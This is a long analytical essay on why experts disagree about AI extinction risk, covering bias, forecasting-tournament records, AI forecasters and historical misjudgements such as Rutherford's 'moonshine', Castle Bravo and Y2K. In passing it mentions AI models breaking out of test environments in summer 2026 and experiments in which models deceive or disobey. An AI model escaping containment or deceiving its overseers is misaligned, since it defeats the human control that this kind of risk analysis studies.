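The companies' interests are harder to interpret. A firm selling AI has reason to tell customers and regulators that its product is safe, and might also have reason to tell investors that the product is powerful enough to end the world. Anyone who attributes both statements to greed can explain whatever the company says. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a POLITICO poll, taken the week after Coxon resigned, in which about half of the Americans polled thought that the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them.

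*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that warnings serve the industry by creating hype. That claim requires that talk of extinction increased investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry. The paper does acknowledge that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, but they could do this whether or not the danger is real.

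### What follows from explaining a belief

Most people would accept that a belief can have a bad cause and still be true, but they easily forget this when an opponent holds the belief.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect dozens of skeptical objections and sort them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Some of their replies are good. For example, they answer the claim that superintelligence is too far off to worry about by pointing out that making it safe might take even longer. But treating every objection as an error makes it easy to skip the hard ones. Several skeptics argue that extinction requires many things to go wrong, any of which might not. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm and would be disastrous in the wrong hands. That doesn't answer the objection,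 which was about how likely extinction is.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* covers similar ground but treats the objections as arguments. For example, it examines what it means for an AI to have goals. A system that always did whatever scored highest on some fixed measure would usually have reason to seize every resource it could, so a lot depends on whether future systems will pursue goals in that strict sense. A skeptic and a concerned expert could usefully argue about that without mentioning each other's motives.

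Learning that someone is biased does matter to anyone who had been relying on their judgement. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and then hears that a respected researcher is alarmed. She thinks there was an 80% chance that he would be alarmed if the danger were real, and a 20% chance if it weren't. Because his alarm is four times as likely if the danger is real, her odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. Then she learns that his friends, employer and funders are all alarmed, and she decides that he was 80% likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger was real. His alarm is no longer evidence either way, so she should go back to 5%.

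Suppose someone raises her estimate of the danger because an expert is worried, then learns that he is biased. She should return to her earlier estimate but shouldn't go any lower, because his bias cancels the evidence she took from his opinion but isn't evidence of safety. Similarly, if she learns that a skeptic's salary depends on AI, she should drop any reassurance she took from his opinion and return to the estimate she had before he spoke. If either of them offered an argument, she can still check it.

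Information avoidance pushes people toward dismissing the danger and selection into worried groups pushes them toward alarm, while optimism, fiction and money can push either way. Nobody has measured how strongly each affects experts' estimates of AI risk, so it is unclear whether together they raise or lower those estimates. The same problem affects the idea that skeptics haven't read enough, though that idea gets some support from Field's finding that experts who knew less about AI safety worried less.

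Yudkowsky, one of the most concerned people in this debate, ends his chapter by warning readers not to use it to attack opponents. He says any uncomfortable truth will look like some psychological error, and people who know many such errors can always find one in an argument they dislike. He advises first showing that the opponent has the facts wrong, because the psychology hardly matters if the facts are right.

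### Checking one's own reasoning

Knowing about a bias usually isn't enough to prevent it. In one experiment Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city had been negligent in taking no precautions against a flood. Among those who knew only what the city had known at the time, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also learned that a flood had followed. A third group learned of the flood but was told not to let hindsight affect them, and 56% still found the city negligent.

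A specific instruction counters bias better than a general appeal to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it doesn't. Telling people to be fair and unbiased had no effect, and they still found more fault with the study whose result they disliked. But when the researchers told people to ask whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, the difference largely disappeared. A skeptic who dismisses the break-outs of summer 2026 because the test environments were badly built could ask whether he would have mentioned the bad design if the models had stayed inside. A concerned expert who counts the break-outs as evidence could ask whether a summer without break-outs would have lowered her estimate of the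 danger.

A simple remedy for deference is to write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, as participants in the 2022 tournament did. Afterwards, it helps to ask where each colleague's number came from. To catch the errors people make with chains of events, an expert can estimate the risk twice, once from the steps that must all go wrong and once from the different ways a disaster could happen. If the first method gives 0.1% and the second gives 30%, at least one contains a mistake that she can look for.

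Gowers's remedy was to read the book he had been avoiding, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He finished it within 24 hours and thought it better than reviews had led him to expect. An expert worried about AI could likewise read a serious catalogue of counterarguments. It may also help to put off the question of what one would have to do. Gowers had tied believing in the danger so closely to the duties it might bring that he couldn't safely consider the danger without facing those duties. Someone who lets herself think "perhaps 10%" before deciding whether to change jobs has less reason to avoid the question.

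## Does anyone's forecasting record earn them more trust?

An expert can correct for every bias she knows about and still be a poor judge of the future. The direct way to test her judgment is to compare her past forecasts with what happened. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later identified superforecasters, began doing this with political experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant.

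### How often confident experts are right

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from them over about twenty years. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did no better than well-read people from other fields, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain did not.

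Tetlock's results show that an expert's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to how often she is right. But it doesn't follow that anything an expert calls impossible has a 15% chance, because Tetlock asked about events that happen fairly often, unlike extinction.

Physicists have been overconfident too, even though they have better theories than political experts and can repeat their measurements. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked 27 measurements of the speed of light that physicists had published between 1875 and 1958. Each measurement's margin of error implied a range that should have contained the true speed 98% of the time. The true speed fell outside that range for three of the 27, or 11% instead of 2%. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometers per second, give or take 4. The true value is 16 higher. Several measurements from the 1930s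 had agreed with one another, which made physicists more confident, but all of them were too low.

Don Moore, Elizabeth Tenney and Uriel Haran reviewed this overprecision in 2015. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, it typically does so about half the time or less. Professionals do the same in their own fields. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey spent a decade asking American chief financial officers for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the next year's stock market return, and the actual return fell within the range 36% of the time.

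These studies give experts on both sides a reason to widen their ranges, but they don't show which side is closer to the truth. Judging that requires the forecasting records of people who disagree about AI.

### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

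| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got, and the superforecasters were further off. A single surprise proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But the experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to get every one of them wrong. The evidence in the experts' favor is therefore probably nearer to 4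 to 1 than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent.

The climate questions make the experts' advantage on AI look less like insight. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters thought 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, so they may have done better on AI partly because AI was the technology that sped up.

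Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile of tournament participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend-extending algorithm.

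The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened. The algorithms' success in this tournament is a reason to respect trends when forecasting the next few years, but it doesn't make them a good guide to unprecedented events.

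### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute sorted participants into four groups by forecasting accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly been skeptics, or mostly concerned, that would have been a reason to trust their side more about 2100.

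Skeptics can't cite the superforecasters' low estimates as the opinion of people with better judgement, because forecasters with better judgement didn't tend to give lower estimates in the tournament. Nor can concerned experts claim that the people who understood the near future best were the most worried.

The tournament could easily have missed a real relationship between forecasting skill and estimates of long-term risk. Its questions covered three years at most and only a few were about AI, so the scores are a rough measure of skill at forecasting AI over decades. Suppose that this long-range skill correlates at 0.3 with low risk estimates, and that scores on the 38 questions correlate at only 0.4 with the skill. The tournament would then show a correlation of about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 between scores and low risk estimates. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations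 of up to 0.15 in either direction. The participants were also all fairly skilled, which makes differences between them harder to detect.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organized the tournament, see another sign that the lack of feedback matters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirmation of their views when they are less likely to get an embarrassing score.

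That may be right, but the pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI around 2045 has no reason to make dramatic forecasts about 2024. Short-term results are equally unlikely to discredit skeptics who give tiny probabilities for 2100. A better test will come in 2030, when the next large group of questions can be resolved. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

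### Surprises since 2021

AI progress had also outpaced forecasts before the tournament. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%. Later reviews disagree about who did worst in Steinhardt's contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters missed by the widest margins, and machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. The results of the 2022 tournament fit the second account better.

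*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus in which forecasters underestimated AI benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their AI forecasts were also much less accurate than is usual for the site.

A group that was already worried about AI did better on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered an online survey, most of them fairly new to the field and expecting human-level AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about tests of AI research skills, but too high on one software benchmark and 20 percentage points too low on cybersecurity. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI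 to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so their accuracy over one year didn't show who was right about the following decade.

The LEAP panel, which includes fewer enthusiasts, underestimated progress by more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In its second survey, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions worth $1 million each. Experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030, according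 to Bazir. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares several groups' forecasting records in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. He suggests that when company leaders promised something within six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

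The company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which marks four of its five settled predictions as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a near hit. The Ledger also picks the most publicized predictions, and five are too few to establish anyone's record.

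Prominent people on both sides have made bad forecasts. The Ledger lists Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 as a miss. Todd notes that a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to anticipate the progress in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus had dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

### People are changing their forecasts

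In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people who answered both times:

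| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Nine months of AI progress narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI's importance from 0.36 to 0.17, with superforecasters moving nearly twice as far as experts. Months of argument in 2022 and 2023, by contrast, had barely changed anyone's view of the risk. The superforecasters' shift is what one would hope to see from good forecasters who had been wrong. However, most individuals stayed within a point of their original answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

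Even the new forecasts may be too low. In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Could AI settle the question?

AI systems now forecast short-range events about as well as skilled people do. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*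 reported a similar tie on its own benchmark. The human forecasts there date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in superforecasters staying ahead.

An AI forecaster could estimate extinction risk without having a career or friends to protect. But it has learned from the writings of the people who disagree, so its estimate wouldn't be independent of theirs, and nobody has scored it on anything like this question. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how little authority such an estimate now has. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centers, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty,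 decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

The contest does test one skeptical argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. If AI systems stay level with the best human forecasters for the next two years, that will support their view that human ability is near the ceiling in some important skills. If the systems become much better than those forecasters, skeptics will have less reason to expect AI to stop near human ability elsewhere.

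### Fast progress and danger are different questions

People who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. Someone who was wrong about when an AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that AI will never kill everyone. The more someone's estimate of the risk relied on slow progress, the more a forecasting error should change it.

The LEAP experts' medians for a catastrophe by 2100, 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, give a rough idea. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures, ignores the cases in between, and used to think rapid progress had a 20% chance. Her overall estimate was

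0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If the surprises of the past few years persuade her to raise her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate almost doubles, to 6.8%. That is a large change for a risk this serious. But her estimate can't rise above 10%, however sure she becomes of rapid progress, unless she also changes her mind about what that progress would lead to.

Skeptics who thought the risk was low because powerful AI was a long way off have the most to reconsider. In 2022, superforecasters doubted that human-level AI would arrive by mid-century. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AI can outdo nearly all professionals at non-physical work, and expected this in 2047 if it happens. This change does much less to weaken the case of skeptics whose main reason is that killing every human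 would be extremely difficult.

Some forecasting errors bear more directly on danger than errors about benchmark scores do. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI thinks most forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help people with only basic training. Forecasters also overestimated public alarm. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. These errors should worry anyone who expected weapons to stay hard to make or the public to demand protection in time. Neither error shows that a catastrophe is likely, since the rating measures what a model could help someone do, and public attention grew sharply after Coxon resigned in September 2026.

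LEAP's panelists treat AI's importance and its harm as separate matters. In the survey where they raised their estimates of AI's importance, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected its effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. They may be too hopeful, but someone can expect a positive effect and still see a 5% or 10% chance of disaster.

### Who is an expert on this risk?

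Nobody has a good forecasting record on all the judgements that go into an estimate of existential risk, which include how capable AI will become, whether people can control it, how governments and companies will react, and whether a disaster would be permanent.

People who build the most advanced AI models know most about what those models can do. They see results months before anyone else, and they have recently been less surprised than outsiders. But they have no special training in how governments behave or how a pandemic spreads, and many have money at stake. Their forecasts have also been better on what models can do than on how quickly people will adopt them, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows.

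Safety researchers study whether people can control AI systems. They know the experiments in which models deceive or disobey, and they have usually thought hardest about how control could fail. They can learn within weeks whether a training method worked in the laboratory, but they have no feedback on whether it would restrain a system far more capable than any that exists. Many also entered the field because they were already worried, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

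Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy across many subjects, which the other groups mostly lack. They are used to asking how often similar things have happened and to changing their estimates when the news changes. But *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that they earned this record on carefully worded questions with clear answers, which are much tidier than real problems. Good overall calibration can also hide errors where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts mostly matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Superforecasters' habit of expecting continuity has repeatedly misled them about AI progress.

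It would be reasonable to give AI developers extra weight on what AI will be able to do in two years, and safety researchers on how control might fail. Superforecasters deserve more weight on whether a law will pass or a company will meet its deadline. None of these advantages justifies simply adopting a group's P(doom), because that estimate also depends on the group's guesses about everything else.

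Historians of technology rarely appear in the surveys, although many arguments on both sides rest on historical claims. They know how long inventions took to spread, which warnings came true, and how institutions responded to accidents. But they can't tell from this history whether AI will resemble electricity, nuclear weapons or the arrival of humans on a new continent, and each comparison suggests a different level of danger.

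## How have experts misjudged dangerous technologies before?

Experts who are concerned about AI often cite scientists who dismissed a danger shortly before it became real, while skeptics cite disasters that experts predicted but that never happened. The best-known cases are more complicated than either side usually presents them.

### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he was still thinking about it as he crossed Southampton Row in London, when he realized that if some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. One splitting atom would set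 off two more, then four, and after twenty steps about a million.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has used this story for years. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that dangerous AI was centuries away, Russell (2014) replied in *Of myths and moonshine* that someone may see how to do something within hours of an authority calling it impossible. His slides for a Future of Life Institute (2017) conference put the two dates under the objection "It'll never happen". In 2019, he concluded in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that humanity can't protect itself by "betting against human ingenuity".

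Richard Rhodes, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine* of his history of the atomic bomb, dates Szilard's idea to 12 September, while BBC's *A Point of View* puts it in early October. The difference of a few weeks matters much less than the fact that Szilard didn't yet know which element would work. His first candidate was beryllium, which can't sustain a chain reaction; a mistake in the published mass of helium had misled him. Parts of the patent he applied for in 1934 were also wrong, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. The first self-sustaining chain reaction came in December 1942. Russell's "hours" therefore cover only the time between the dismissal and the idea. Making the idea work took nine years,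 which is still very fast for something a leading expert thought would probably never happen.

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing and had good evidence that it would fail, but he didn't have good evidence that every method would. Physicists were splitting atoms with beams of protons, which nuclei repel, so few protons hit their target and the beam used far more energy than it released. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, which have no charge, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. In *Nature*'s summary of the speech, Rutherford warns people who "look for sources of power in atomic transmutations". In a fuller version, which Szilard's editors quote from a biography, he adds that we are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy usefully.

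Rutherford may also have been less confident than he sounded. He knew how much energy the nucleus held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared its release before people had learned to live in peace. According to the historian John Jenkin, he privately advised a senior British defense official to keep an eye on the subject. Public dismissals by AI experts may be an equally poor guide to the probabilities they would give if asked.

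### What Fermi meant by "remote"

By early 1939 physicists knew that uranium could split, but not whether splitting released spare neutrons. Szilard wanted to keep the research secret in case it led to a German bomb. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to talk to Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask what he meant. Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him, he said "remote" meant 10%. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

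Concerned experts still repeat this exchange, for example in If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. But it is weak evidence that Fermi, like Rutherford, gave too low a number. Experiments at Columbia in March 1939 did find about two neutrons released for each one absorbed, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. Still, a single surprise proves little, and nobody had yet measured the neutrons when Fermi made his estimate. Szilard's own record was poor by then, since he had been wrong about beryllium and had abandoned the whole idea weeks earlier. Fermi also set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, so he did not ignore the possibility.

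In Szilard's account, Rabi objected to the word "remote" rather than to the 10% estimate. Fermi used the word to mean improbable, but Rabi thought it was wrong for a 10% chance of death. Szilard thought he and Fermi had a similar disagreement about being "conservative". Both wanted to be, but Fermi took it to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Measuring the neutrons settled the question about uranium, but the two men kept arguing about secrecy. They published their results after a French team published first.

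### The reaction that Castle Bravo's designers discounted

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of five or six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 million tons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Brookings.

About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. The designers expected little from the other 60%, which was lithium-7. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. Although this step uses up energy, the extra tritium then fused, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb.

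Historians disagree about how the designers went wrong. In *Britain and the H-Bomb*, Lorna Arnold wrote that they ignored the lithium-7 reaction, and that a last-minute warning reached the test site too late. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that they ignored it. In a discussion below his post *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he points out that the designers were already planning to test lithium-7 as a fuel, so they must have made some estimate of how well it would burn. Arnold's account implies that they forgot the reaction, while Wellerstein's implies that they considered it and were too confident that it would be small, a mistake that better checklists wouldn't have prevented.

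Other predictions for the same series of tests were also wrong. Sonicbomb's *Operation Castle* lists two devices that more than doubled their predicted yields and one that fell far short. The designers knew enough to build hydrogen bombs but not to predict their yields closely.

The worst harm came from fallout. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a US government history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), counts about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat were also exposed. The larger yield made this worse, but Wellerstein thinks the disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainty about yield and weather, because exploding such a bomb on a coral reef was bound to produce heavy fallout. A similar test on another reef in 1952 should have warned the planners. But the fallout from that test blew out to sea, and the radiation monitors seem to have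 been only on islands, so many planners believed there had been very little fallout.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Twelve years before Castle Bravo, some of the same physicists had considered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that a bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the fire might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the group, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely.

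Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller analysis in 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They deliberately overstated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. They divided the losses by the gains to get what they called a safety factor, and a factor above 1 meant that the fire would go out.

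The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an atomic bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. Even in air that hot, the electrons would lose more energy by colliding with light, a loss not included in the 1.6.

In their 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this story and said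 that ignition had been impossible. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have derived one from a ratio of energy losses to gains.

Since then, countries have exploded hundreds of larger bombs in the atmosphere, including a Soviet one of 50 megatons, without igniting it. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that American physicists made two major calculations about thermonuclear reactions and got one right and one wrong. He doesn't conclude that the air had a 50% chance of catching fire, and the calculation about the atmosphere was less sensitive to error. Bravo's designers needed a good estimate of the yield, and misjudging one reaction was enough to make theirs wrong. The physicists who studied the atmosphere only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could make every doubtful assumption in the dangerous direction and check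 whether the answer changed. Physicists later made similar safety arguments for particle colliders.

Physicists once investigated whether the world might end and used a calculation to correctly rule it out. Skeptics who cite this case are right about the history, but nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

### Famine, engineered bacteria and the year 2000

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any new emergency programs. Famines killed a few million people during that decade, far fewer than he predicted, and the world now feeds more than twice as many people as it did in 1968.

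New crops helped avert the famines that Ehrlich predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of high-yielding varieties and fertilizer. His forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no crash program could prevent the famines. A forecast of famine unless harvests rose quickly would have held up much better. In 2009, Paul and Anne Ehrlich thought the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

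Estimates of AI risk are ambiguous in the same way. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe might mean the chance if companies continue as they are, which can be right even if governments step in and no catastrophe occurs. But if the 30% is an overall estimate, it already accounts for governments stepping in, so the forecaster can't later use that as an excuse.

In the 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus would escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists called for a pause on the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines.

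Nothing terrible happened, but that alone couldn't show whether the rules had prevented a disaster or there had been none to prevent. Researchers at the NIH therefore tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumors in mice into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria caused far fewer infections than the virus itself, and in most of the tests they caused none. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978 onward, and biologists have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments. The danger they had feared was mostly absent, and the false alarm delayed some of their work and led to the building of some expensive laboratories.

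The fear of escaped laboratory bacteria can fairly be called a false alarm, but other uses of gene splicing could still be dangerous. The organizers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice.

The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read "00" as 1900. Some people predicted failures of power, banking and transport. Governments and companies worldwide spent roughly $300 billion or more on fixes, and almost everything worked on 1 January 2000.

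The Y2K fault was certainly real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Some systems that people had missed did fail, including a hospital computer in northern England that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome risk results. But the economist John Quiggin and others have pointed out that countries and small organizations that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Defenders of the spending on repairs reply that these places had fewer old computers, used software that suppliers had already corrected, and could learn from everyone else's repairs. That partly explains why they had so few problems, but probably not completely. So the repairs prevented a lot of errors, but the predicted collapse was unlikely even with far less preparation.

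Even this much of an answer is possible because only some places prepared. With a single AI system that could threaten everyone at once, there would be no unprepared country to compare with. If such a system arrived and people survived, experts could argue for decades about whether the precautions had saved them.

### What such cases can prove

Rutherford's remark is famous because he was wrong. Hardly anyone retells the times physicists correctly dismissed an idea, such as the 1989 claim that a tabletop device could produce nuclear fusion at room temperature. Suppose experts had issued 1,000 warnings about new technologies over the past century, and 50 came true. A concerned writer could describe only those 50, or a skeptic only the other 950, and readers of either account couldn't tell what share of the warnings had come true.

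Nobody has a list of all the warnings. Online collections, such as the website of groundless fears that DeepLearning.AI drew on, include only cases that fit the collector's theme. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to be more systematic. Writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, they examined 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four were clear cases of governments acting against a danger that didn't exist, including the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. In many of the others, the risk was real or still disputed, or no government had acted.

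Hansen and Tickner's count of four out of 88 shows that skeptics' lists of false alarms need checking before anyone relies on them, but it doesn't measure how often warnings are false. They started with supposed false alarms, not all warnings, and excluded those that governments had ignored. They were also writing for a report that defended precaution, which may have influenced how they judged borderline cases.

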